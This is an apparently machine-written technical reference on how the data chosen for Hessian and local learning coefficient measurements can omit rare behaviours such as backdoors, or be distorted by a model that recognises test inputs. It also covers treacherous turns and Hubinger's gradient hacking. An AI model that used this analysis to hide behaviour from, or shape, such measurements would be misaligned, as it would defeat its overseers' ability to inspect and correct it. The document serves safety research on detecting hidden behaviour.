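# How the choice of data shapes loss-landscape measurements of neural networks, and whether a model could exploit it

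## Loss-landscape measurements and the data they use

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the right answers. The loss on a given dataset, as a function of the weights, is the network's loss landscape. Small changes to the trained weights raise the loss steeply in some directions and barely change it in others. Two measurements describe the landscape's shape around the trained weights. The Hessian is a matrix that describes curvature, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the set of nearby weights with almost equal loss shrinks as the standard for "almost equal" tightens.

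Both measurements depend on the data as well as the weights, because computing a loss requires inputs and correct answers. Suppose some weights in a translation network matter only for Finnish. If a researcher measures the loss on French sentences, changing those weights has no effect on it, so the landscape looks flat in those directions. On Finnish sentences, the same changes ruin the translations, so the landscape looks steep.

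The choice of data matters because researchers can't measure a network on every input it will ever receive. The inputs they leave out may include some that would reveal what they most want to find, such as a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. A capable model might also recognise the inputs that researchers use for measuring and process them differently from others.

### The loss on a dataset

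The inputs and labels on which someone computes a loss-landscape measurement are the estimation data. With $n$ examples, the loss at weights $w$ is an average:

$$L_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w), \qquad \ell_i(w) = -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

Here $p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y_i$ on input $x_i$. For a language model, the label is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Theorists prefer the population loss $L(w)$, the average loss over the whole distribution the examples come from. The loss on the estimation data serves as an estimate of it.

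A toy network with two weights shows how the loss landscape depends on the data. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the correct answer is always 0, and the loss is the mean squared error. The trained weights are $(0,0)$. If every input is $(1,0)$, the loss is $w_1^2$, which doesn't depend on $w_2$. If half the inputs are $(1,0)$ and half are $(0,1)$, the loss is $\tfrac12 w_1^2 + \tfrac12 w_2^2$.

### The Hessian

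The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Since the loss is an average over examples, so is the Hessian:

$$H(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla^2 \ell_i(w).$$

From a minimum of the loss, a small step $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. The eigenvalues of $H$ give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. In the toy network, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0 when every input is $(1,0)$, and both are 1 for the even mixture.

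Averaging dilutes whatever is particular to a few examples. If one example in 10,000 has curvature 100 in some direction and the others have none, the Hessian shows 0.01. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, put this effect to use. Earlier work had found that the loss on a memorised passage is sharply curved. Merullo and colleagues argue that each passage is sharp in a direction of its own, so that over many passages these directions look flat, while directions that many inputs share stay curved. They estimated curvature in a language model with 7 billion weights from about 20 million tokens of text, then removed the low-curvature components from three layers. Exact recitation of a set of memorised passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Scores on arithmetic-heavy tasks fell to between 66% and 74% of their earlier level,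 whereas logical reasoning stayed within a few points of its own. So the "flat" directions were doing real work, for inputs too few or too varied to show in the average. (The curvature in this experiment comes from K-FAC, an approximation to a relative of the Hessian, so the result supports the point about averaging better than it supports any claim about exact eigenvalues.)

Researchers don't write out the full Hessian of a language model, because its size grows with the square of the number of weights. Instead, they multiply it by chosen vectors. They shift the weights slightly along a direction $v$ and compute the gradient of the loss, do the same in the opposite direction, and divide the difference between the gradients by the distance between the two points. Repeating this with suitable vectors gives an estimate of the spread of the Hessian's eigenvalues. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at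 Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) applies this method to models of up to 100 billion weights. Each multiplication takes two passes over the same slice of data, which the researchers have to choose.

These measurements can use a small slice of the data. *WinQ* (2026) computes its spectrum from 200,000 tokens of training text. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) computes the largest eigenvalue from 500 examples in MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics questions, with a loss that counts only the tokens of the answer. In the same paper, a comparison with 10,000 examples from the same collection shows that about 500 give a stable estimate. This settles the concern about sampling noise, but it doesn't test whether another kind of text, such as legal prose, would give a different value.

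A further limitation is that zero curvature in a direction does not show whether the loss is constant along it. The losses $w^4$ and $0$ both have a second derivative of zero at the origin, but only $w^4$ rises when the weight moves. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), an early study of how these eigenvalues relate to data and architecture, described the Hessian of the loss as "very singular", which means that it has directions of zero curvature.

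### The local learning coefficient

The LLC resolves that ambiguity. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted Watanabe's global quantity to the neighbourhood of a single trained network.

For a local minimum $w^*$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the loss at $w^*$ by less than $\epsilon$. The LLC measures how fast $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero.

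With a single weight, the volume is a length. If the loss is $w^2$, the weights within tolerance run from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $V(\epsilon) = 2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, then $V(\epsilon) = 2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times shorter but the second only 10 times shorter. A loss of $5w^2$ has a narrower interval than $w^2$ but the same exponent, so the LLC does not depend on ordinary steepness, which is what the Hessian measures.

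For any number of weights the definition is

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in the examples above. A lower LLC means a more degenerate minimum, one with more ways to move the weights at little or no cost. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the contributions add: 1/2 for each quadratic weight, 1/4 for each quartic one, nothing for a weight that the loss ignores. The LLC therefore behaves a little like a count of the weights in use, divided by two.

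The LLC depends on the data distribution, as Lau and colleagues state and as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) also state in *You Are What You Eat*. In the toy network, it is 1/2 when every input is $(1,0)$ and 1 for the mixture. This dependence is easy to overlook because the LLC, unlike many Hessian-based measures of flatness, stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates for the weights. That invariance means superficial differences in how someone writes the network down don't affect the LLC, but a change of data still can.

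### Estimating the LLC

Measuring a volume in millions of dimensions directly is hopeless. The estimator of Lau and colleagues works by disturbing the weights at random, in a controlled way, and recording how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big].$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_w$ runs over the localised posterior, a probability distribution over nearby weights that favours low loss and closeness to the trained weights:

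$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and its theoretical value is $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly the distribution penalises distance from $w^*$.

A single quadratic weight shows why this recovers the exponent. Take $L_n = aw^2$ and leave out the spring. The posterior is then a bell curve with variance $1/(2n\beta a)$, the mean loss is $a$ times that variance, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. The steepness $a$ has dropped out, as it should. The same calculation with $w^4$ gives 1/4. Putting the spring back changes the quadratic answer to

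$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{2n\beta a}{2n\beta a + \gamma},$$

which falls short of 1/2 when $\gamma$ is large or the direction is shallow. A practical estimate is therefore somewhat sensitive to steepness after all. Lau and colleagues conjecture, without a proof, that the spring leaves the coefficient intact under suitable conditions on $\gamma$, and they warn that too strong a spring drowns out the signal from the data.

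To draw weights from the localised posterior, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a random walk that starts at $w^*$. One step from the current weights $w_t$ is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w^* - w_t)\Big] + \text{noise},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $B$ is a small random batch of the estimation data, $L_B$ is the loss on that batch, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\eta$ for each weight. The first term pushes downhill on the batch, the second pulls back towards the trained weights, and the noise keeps the walk exploring. After many steps, one averages the losses along the way.

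Data enter this procedure in several places:

- The training data fixed the starting point $w^*$.
- The estimation data set the baseline $L_n(w^*)$, the loss before any disturbance.
- At every step, a batch of estimation data supplies the gradient, and so steers the walk towards some neighbouring weights and away from others.
- The estimation data also score the weights that the walk visits. To save computation, Lau and colleagues reuse the batch losses from the gradient step for this.
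- The size of the dataset sets $n$ and, through it, the theoretical value of $\beta$.

Everything in the walk except the spring and the noise depends on the data, so the same examples affect both where the walk goes and how high the loss appears at each point it visits.

Estimates of the learning coefficient can be checked in deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with nothing nonlinear between them, because mathematicians know the exact value there. Lau and colleagues found close agreement in networks of up to 100 million weights. They drew inputs at random from a fixed range and labeled them with the same network whose coefficient they were estimating, so the test checks the sampling method, not how the choice of data affects the estimates. For a standard image classifier, no exact value is available, and they recommend comparing estimates between similar models rather than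 treating any one estimate as an absolute quantity.

### Why safety researchers are interested

Much of the interest in the LLC comes from using it to track how a model develops during training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model of about 3 million weights and estimated its LLC at many points during training. For these estimates, they used lines of text set aside from the same collection as the training data. Each estimate used 20 random walks of 200 steps, with the same batches and noise each time, so that differences between checkpoints would come from the weights. They drew a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for matching changes inside the model.

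| Stage | Ends at step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What Hoogland and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short phrases; use of word position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
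| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change |

Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. Induction heads locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. The third stage stands out because the loss hardly changed and the LLC fell while a new mechanism was forming.

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds. In a second network, trained on a regression task, two common Hessian statistics (the trace and the largest eigenvalues) did not reveal three of the four boundaries found using the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. They have not shown that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, or the reverse.

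The argument for studying such structure is that ordinary testing can miss it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that two networks can score equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and then behave differently on new inputs. Singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples will favour the solution with the lower value of roughly $nL_n + \lambda \log n$, where $L_n$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the LLC. A simpler solution with a slightly higher loss therefore wins as long as $n/\log n$ is below the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss. If its LLC is lower by 10 and its loss is higher by 0.01, it wins until about 9,100 examples. If the simpler solution is a shortcut that only resembles what the designers wanted, the learner will prefer the shortcut in that range. The theorem covers Bayesian inference, and only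 a modest number of experiments support applying it to ordinary training. *Patterning* (2026) and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) build on the same theory.

In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Jesse Hoogland, who directs the research organisation Timaeus, hoped that a better-developed theory would someday help detect that a model is planning a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it can act against its overseers and then does so. No LLC measurement has yet done anything like this. Hoogland also said that the geometry "depends on the data you're evaluating your model on", and presented this as an opportunity, because researchers may learn what a component is for by computing a data-refined LLC, which uses a chosen distribution other than the training distribution. The dependence on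 data also makes a treacherous turn difficult to detect, because the model withholds the behaviour on the inputs its overseers are likely to have.

### Omission and distortion

Researchers who look for hidden behaviour already have a more direct tool, the activation probe. This is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether the model is being deceptive, from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on an input. A probe works on one input at a time and does not change the weights. If a model recognises a test and its activations differ as a result, the probe's output can change too. It is less clear whether a loss-landscape measurement has the same weakness, because SGLD perturbs the weights, including any that the model uses to recognise the test.

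Tools of this sort are usually tested on backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a network, along with a trigger, the input feature that switches it on. For example, an image classifier might label road signs correctly except when a yellow square appears in the corner. Backdoors are artificial, but the experimenter knows what is hidden and can run any measurement with and without the trigger. A treacherous turn would need a subtler trigger, because the model would have to work out from context whether it was being tested or actually used. That ability is part of what researchers call situational awareness, and current language models show some of it.

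One of the two ways a measurement can then mislead is omission, where the estimation data never exercise a mechanism and so the measurement does not include it. When SGLD runs on photographs without yellow squares, the weights that serve only the backdoor can drift, because no example penalises the drift. This happens without any action by the network. The Finnish weights in the translation network drift for the same reason.

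Distortion occurs when the network recognises the estimation data and responds in a way that changes the measured value. For example, a language model may have seen a well-known benchmark so often that it answers those questions from memory, but reasons through similar questions that are new to it. An LLC computed on the benchmark would reflect the memory-based mechanism. The value could be higher or lower than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and that difference is the distortion. The model must recognise the data for this to happen but need not intend the effect, although a model that wanted to mislead its overseers might seek it.

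In both cases, the calculation can be correct for the dataset used, and the mistake is applying the result to other inputs. Adding photographs with yellow squares would fix the omission. The distortion would remain even with more questions from the famous benchmark, because correcting it requires inputs that the model cannot distinguish from those it receives in ordinary use.

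## Theory: what a measurement on one dataset leaves out

Omission follows from the fact that the loss is an average. Suppose that a share $e$ of the estimation data consists of some rare kind of input, such as photographs with a yellow square, and that the rest are ordinary. The loss is then

$$L(w) = (1-e)\,L_{\text{ord}}(w) + e\,L_{\text{rare}}(w),$$

and differentiating twice gives

$$H = (1-e)\,H_{\text{ord}} + e\,H_{\text{rare}}.$$

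The Hessian of the loss on a data mixture is exactly the weighted sum of the Hessians on its parts, at any parameter values, trained or untrained. The same is true of the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues), but usually not of individual eigenvalues, because the Hessians of the parts can have different eigenvectors.

Suppose moving the weights along a direction $v$ leaves every output on ordinary inputs unchanged. The ordinary loss is then constant along $v$, so $H_{\text{ord}}v = 0$ and the total curvature along $v$ is $e\,v^\top H_{\text{rare}}v$. If the dataset has no rare inputs, the measured curvature along $v$ is zero, however steep the loss on rare inputs is.

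A flat direction on ordinary data is weak evidence of hidden behaviour, because most flat directions have nothing to do with it. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights leading into such a neuron and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged on every possible input. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, counted directions of this sort for a small image classifier with 410,880 weights. They removed its internal nonlinearities to make an exact count possible, and kept only the 100 strongest patterns of variation in the images. In that simplified network, 383,232 directions were flat for any input, 26,748 were flat only because of the images, and 900 were curved. A direction that is flat on one dataset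 and curved on another is much more informative than one known only to be flat on ordinary data.

### An example with two blocks of weights

The LLC leaves out behaviour that is absent from the dataset in the same way, but adding a few rare examples affects its estimated value differently from its exact value. Both values can be calculated in a small case.

Block A has 100 weights, $a$, which the network uses only on ordinary inputs. Block B has 20 weights, $b$, which it uses only on rare ones. The trained weights are all zero, and the loss is $\tfrac12 h\lVert a\rVert^2$ on an ordinary input and $\tfrac12 h\lVert b\rVert^2$ on a rare one, with curvature $h = 1$. The estimator uses $n\beta = 1000$ and localisation strength $\gamma = 10$. At the theoretical inverse temperature $\beta = 1/\log n$, this corresponds to about 9,100 examples.

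By the mixture identity, the Hessian has 100 eigenvalues equal to $(1-e)h$ and 20 equal to $eh$. The previous section worked out the estimate for one quadratic weight. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, gives an exact formula for any quadratic loss, and at a minimum it reduces to a sum of such estimates, one for each eigenvalue $\kappa_i$:

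$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta\kappa_i}{n\beta\kappa_i + \gamma}.$$

For the two blocks this becomes

$$\hat\lambda = 50\,s(1-e) + 10\,s(e), \qquad s(e) = \frac{1000e}{1000e + 10}.$$

| Share of rare inputs, $e$ | Block A adds | Block B adds | Estimate | Exact LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.50 | 0 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 49.50 | 0.91 | 50.4 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 49.50 | 5.00 | 54.5 | 60 |
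| 0.1 | 49.45 | 9.09 | 58.5 | 60 |

If the dataset has no rare inputs, block B adds nothing, although it may hold a complete behaviour. With one rare input in 1,000, the estimate rises by less than 2%, while the exact LLC is already at its full value of 60.

The sum in the estimate is half of what the physicist David MacKay called effective dimensionality in 1992. He wanted to count the directions in weight space that the data had constrained. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, define it as $\sum_i \kappa_i/(\kappa_i + z)$, where in our case $z = \gamma/(n\beta)$. Eigenvalues $\kappa_i$ far above $z$ count as about 1 and those far below it as about 0. Maddox and colleagues prove that in a Bayesian linear model with $k$ weights and only $n < k$ examples, $k-n$ directions keep exactly the spread they had before any data arrived. The same is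 true of block B when $e = 0$. Each of its weights has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, about 0.32, which depends only on the pull towards the trained weights. At $e = 0.1$, the data reduce this standard deviation to about 0.095.

### Why the exact value jumps

The exact LLC is an exponent, and the share of rare inputs affects only the constant in front. For any $e$ strictly between 0 and 1, the volume of nearby weights within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the minimum is

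$$V(\epsilon) = C\,(1-e)^{-50}\,e^{-10}\,\epsilon^{60},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $e$ or $\epsilon$. Making the rare inputs rarer enlarges the volume enormously, but it still shrinks as the 60th power of the tolerance. At $e = 0$, the loss no longer limits block B, and the exponent drops to 50. Lau and colleagues' statement that the LLC depends on the data distribution is therefore true in a peculiar way. The LLC depends on which behaviours the data exercise at all, but in this example not on how often.

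The jump comes from taking the tolerance to zero. Suppose "nearby" means that the weights of block B can move a distance of at most 1. At $e = 0.001$, moving them the full distance raises the average loss by only 0.0005. While the tolerance is well above 0.0005, the volume shrinks with an exponent near 50, almost as if block B didn't exist. The exponent of 60 appears only when the tolerance is well below that increase in loss. For any positive share, a tolerance that goes to zero eventually falls below the corresponding increase.

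Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should often stop before the limit, since a trained network implements its algorithm only up to some noise. They define a learning coefficient at a chosen tolerance,

$$\lambda(\epsilon) = \epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon),$$

and illustrate it with the loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$ for a very small $c$. At large tolerances the quartic term dominates and the coefficient is 1/4. At tiny ones the quadratic term takes over and it is 1/2. The two terms are equal at $w = c$, so the change happens at a loss of about $c^4$. (Bushnaq and colleagues print $c^{1/4}$, which looks like a slip.) Rare behaviour resembles the quadratic term in this example: the coefficient includes it only at a fine enough tolerance.

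The estimator also has a finite tolerance, which $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ together determine. If $\gamma$ stays fixed while $n\beta$ grows without limit, $s(e)$ approaches 1 for every positive $e$, and the estimate for the two blocks approaches 60. No practical estimate reaches that limit, so the gradual column of the table is the relevant one for researchers.

### How rare is too rare

Half of block B's contribution appears when $s(e) = \tfrac12$, that is, when the data constrain its weights exactly as strongly as the pull towards the trained weights does. Setting $n\beta e h = \gamma$ gives the threshold

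$$e_{1/2} = \frac{\gamma}{n\beta h},$$

which is 0.01 in the example. It isn't a sharp cut-off. At a tenth of this share the estimate includes 9% of the block's contribution, and at ten times the share it includes 91%.

High curvature can make up for rarity, because only the product of curvature and frequency matters. A behaviour with $h = 100$ would reach the halfway point if it occurred on one input in 10,000. Mechanisms that small changes to the weights ruin are therefore easier to include than robust ones, such as a hidden behaviour that survives considerable disturbance.

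At the theoretical value of $\beta$, the threshold is better described as a number of rare examples than as a share. Multiplying $e_{1/2}$ by $n$ gives $\gamma\log n/h$, or about 91 rare examples among 9,100. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs, reaching the halfway point takes about 190 million examples, about 190 of them rare. A larger dataset therefore helps, slowly, as long as $n\beta$ grows with it. If a researcher fixes $n\beta$ at a convenient value, adding more data of the same kind does not change $e_{1/2}$.

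A random sample may also miss rare examples entirely. If a behaviour occurs on one input in 100,000, a random sample of 9,100 inputs has about a 91% chance of containing no instance of it. When that happens, the relevant share is zero, and no choice of settings can recover the missing behaviour.

Frequency seems to matter in a similar way in real language models. In the experiment that removed low-curvature components, Merullo and colleagues also tested several types of factual knowledge, ordered roughly by how often the related names occur together in text. Accuracy on the rarest types, such as which person runs a given company, fell by 78% relative to the unedited model. Accuracy on common types, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. The ordering uses a proxy for frequency taken from an older model, so the result supports the general trend but doesn't test the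 formula.

### A theorem for language models

The threshold above assumes a quadratic loss and separate blocks. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) proves a related result without either assumption. It starts from a table of how likely each continuation is after each context. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into patterns, called modes, each with a numerical strength. One mode in a large collection of English text links phrases such as "in order" and "in response" to the next word "to". In the simplest kind of mode, one context always leads to one continuation that never follows anything else. The strength of such a mode is the square root of the context's probability, so a context with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gives a mode of strength 0.01.

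Chen and Murfet then discard the modes below a chosen cut-off and take the closest valid probability distribution to what is left. Their theorem bounds the difference between the LLC estimates computed on the full and the simplified distribution. It makes these assumptions:

- Wherever SGLD goes, the gradients of the two losses differ by less than $A$, and the losses themselves by less than $B$.
- The loss changes by at most $Q$ per unit of distance in weight space, and its gradient by at most $M$. The number $M$ therefore caps the curvature.
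- The pull towards the trained weights is stronger than the steepest curvature, in the sense that $\gamma > n\beta M$, and the steps are small enough.
- SGLD stays in a bounded region where the network gives no continuation a probability near zero.
- The dataset and the batches are large enough for their averages to be close to the true ones.

With a constant step size, and apart from a margin that shrinks as the data grow, the two estimates then differ with high probability by less than

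$$\frac{n\beta\, Q A}{\gamma/(n\beta) - M} + 2n\beta B.$$

To prove this, Chen and Murfet run two random walks from the same point with the same noise, one on each distribution. At every step, the difference in gradients, which is at most $A$, can push the walks apart and curvature can widen the gap, while the pull towards the starting point narrows it. Because the pull is stronger than the effect of curvature, the gap never exceeds roughly $A/(\gamma/(n\beta) - M)$. Multiplying this distance by $Q$ converts it to a difference in loss. The same weights can also have different losses on the two distributions, and the term with $B$ accounts for this once along the walk and once at the baseline.

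The proof uses the two distributions only through $A$, $B$ and the regularity conditions, so it also applies when one distribution contains only ordinary inputs and the other mixes in a share $e$ of rare ones. Then $A$ is $e$ times the largest gap between the rare and ordinary gradients, and $B$ is $e$ times the largest gap between the two losses, so the bound is proportional to $e$. For Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights, Chen and Murfet report using $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$. With these settings, the bound is $10A + 20B$ if $M = 20$ and $Q = 10$. If the gradients also never differ by more than 20 and the losses never differ by more than 10, any behaviour that appears on only one input in 10,000 can change the estimate by at most about 0.04.

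Chen and Murfet interpret the inverse temperature $\beta$ as a control on resolution. Since $\beta$ multiplies the bound, two distributions stay indistinguishable at a higher $\beta$ only if $A$ and $B$ are smaller, which means discarding only weaker modes. Raising $\beta$ should thus bring rarer patterns into the estimate. In the two-block example with $e = 0.001$, raising $n\beta$ from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the included part of block B from 9% to 91%, as expected, but with $e = 0$ it has no effect.

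It is less certain how far the theorem applies in practice. The settings for Pythia-6.9B require $M$ to be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measured value for large language models, but they cite a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 150 in an image classifier with only 270,000 weights. Halving $n\beta$ and doubling $\gamma$ would raise the limit to 120, still below 150.

In the quadratic formula, the condition $\gamma > n\beta M$ means that every direction contributes less than half of its full value, including the directions that ordinary inputs use. The theorem therefore guarantees insensitivity to rare patterns only where the estimator is already insensitive to much else. The two-block example violates the condition, since $n\beta h$ is 1,000 and $\gamma$ is 10. With the Pythia settings, a direction contributes half of its full value when its share of inputs times its curvature is 30,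 so a behaviour on one input in 10,000 would need a curvature of 300,000 to reach that point. This extrapolates from a quadratic toy model to a network whose landscape is not quadratic, but it suggests that such settings are poorly suited to finding rare behaviour.

Chen and Murfet's main reason for expecting a small $A$ does not apply to hidden behaviour either. They argue that a network has little gradient for patterns beyond its capacity to learn. But a backdoor is a pattern the network has learned, and disturbing the network's weights can produce a large gradient on triggered inputs. For a backdoor, $A$ is small only because triggered inputs are rare in the estimation data. Chen and Murfet's treatment also requires large batches, which they call a weakness. With batches of 32 and one rare input in 1,000, about 97% of batches contain no rare input, and the rest push the walk strongly.

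### When behaviours share weights

Real networks share weights between behaviours, but a measurement can still miss a behaviour because the loss can be flat along a direction that combines several weights, even if it depends on each of them. For example, two weights could have a loss of $\tfrac12(w_1 + w_2)^2$ on ordinary inputs and $\tfrac12(w_1 - w_2)^2$ on rare ones. Both losses depend on both weights, but raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount doesn't change the loss on ordinary inputs. A measurement on ordinary inputs therefore misses the rare behaviour, just as it misses block B.

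The effect is different when rare and ordinary behaviour share directions. Suppose the rare behaviour needs 20 directions, but 15 of them are among the 100 that ordinary inputs already use, perhaps because a backdoor reuses the normal machinery for producing a label. Ordinary data then constrain those 15, so an estimate on ordinary data includes them, and adding rare inputs raises the exact LLC only from 50 to 52.5. The estimate on ordinary data captures more of the mechanism, but the change that would reveal it is smaller, and a single total doesn't show that some of the directions serve both behaviours.

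*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) counts the curved directions exactly for deep networks without nonlinearities. For squared error and weight matrices of full rank, the part of the Hessian that remains when the network fits its labels has rank $q(r + K - q)$. Here $r$ is the number of independent directions in the inputs, $K$ is the number of outputs, and $q$ is the smallest of $r$, $K$ and the widths of the hidden layers. With 10 outputs, wide hidden layers and inputs that span 50 directions, the rank is 500. Rare inputs that introduce one new direction raise it to 510, even though all inputs share the weights of every layer after the first. Rare inputs that only recombine the 50 existing directions do not change the rank.

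How much a trained network shares between different kinds of data seems to vary by layer. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, about 1% of the total, which it could only memorise. They then computed the Fisher matrix, a close relative of the Hessian that measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, and kept only a layer's most sensitive directions. In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on photographs, but the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it was trained on. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise rose together throughout as more directions were kept. The two-block picture therefore approximates the first layer of this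 network fairly well but the last layer poorly.

The noise images also shared directions with each other. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine strongest directions of a single noise image, accuracy on the noise images as a group fell from 100% to 75.6%. Doing the same for an ordinary photograph lowered test accuracy by about one point. Rare inputs can add up to a visible block only if they rely on common directions. If the network memorises each one separately, the share to compare with the threshold is that of a single example.

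In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the training photographs wrong labels, so that the network had to memorise them, and computed the Fisher matrix with and without those photographs. Across the whole network, the top directions from the clean photographs mostly served the real task. When the sample included the mislabelled photographs, the top directions mixed the real task with the memorised labels. The mixture identity suggests this would happen at a share of 10%, but sharing probably contributes too, because the mislabelled photographs are otherwise ordinary images.

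The two-block example also oversimplifies by placing the trained weights at a minimum for both kinds of input. Suppose a researcher adds photographs with yellow squares and labels them correctly, while the backdoored network gives them the wrong label. The loss on those photographs is high, and some changes to the weights would lower it. Cai shows that in directions with a slope $g$ and no curvature, the estimate is $-(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$. With the example's settings, an overall slope of just 0.01 contributes $-10$, which is equal in size to the most that block B could add, but opposite in sign. Giving the photographs the backdoor's labels would avoid most of this, but the researcher would need to know what the backdoor does.

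Finally, few directions in a real network are likely to be perfectly flat on ordinary inputs. If changing the backdoor's weights also disturbs ordinary outputs slightly, ordinary data will show some curvature in those directions. In the example, a curvature of 0.01 from this effect would be enough for the measurement to include half of block B, even with no triggered inputs. The experiments on networks with planted behaviour examine whether backdoors produce that much curvature on ordinary data.

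## Theory: what a model that recognises the data could change

For distortion to occur, the network's response to data it recognises must reach the measured value. That is harder than it sounds, because the model controls only its outputs while someone measures it. (The worked calculations in this section are this reference's own. Where a result comes from a source, the text names it.)

The trained network's own answers determine only the baseline of the LLC estimate, $L_n(w^*)$. The rest comes from the slightly altered copies that SGLD produces. Each copy computes its answers from its own weights and the current input, with no record of earlier copies or of how far the walk has gone. The copies can therefore respond to the data in a coordinated way only if both the recognition and the response persist across a whole neighbourhood of weights. In the two-block example, they must persist when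 every weight changes at once, typically by between 0.03 and 0.32.

For the Hessian, the chain rule separates what depends on the trained network's answers from what depends on its neighbours. Take a classifier with two possible labels, 0 and 1, and a single output $z$, the logit, which it converts to a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for label 1. Then

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla z_i \nabla z_i^\top + (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla^2 z_i\Big].$$

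The factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ and $p_i - y_i$ depend only on how the trained network answers. The derivatives of $z_i$ describe how the answer would change if the weights changed. A model can alter the factors by answering differently, but the derivatives depend on the weights that training produced.

Chen and Murfet's theorem also limits distortion when one dataset is a famous benchmark and the other contains new questions of the same kind. It requires the losses and gradients to stay close across the whole region, so identical answers from the trained network are not enough.

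### How training could shape a neighbourhood

Researchers have debated a more ambitious version of this idea under the name gradient hacking. *Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) used the term for a model that deliberately acts to make gradient descent, the standard training method, update it in a particular way. In one of Hubinger's examples, the model checks whether its goal has changed and fails badly if it has. Any change to the goal would then raise the loss, creating a "ridge in the loss landscape" that would steer training away from such changes. Hubinger worried mainly that if developers can inspect a model only once, after training, a deceptive model might steer training towards a version whose deception their tools can't detect. He proposed running the tools throughout training.

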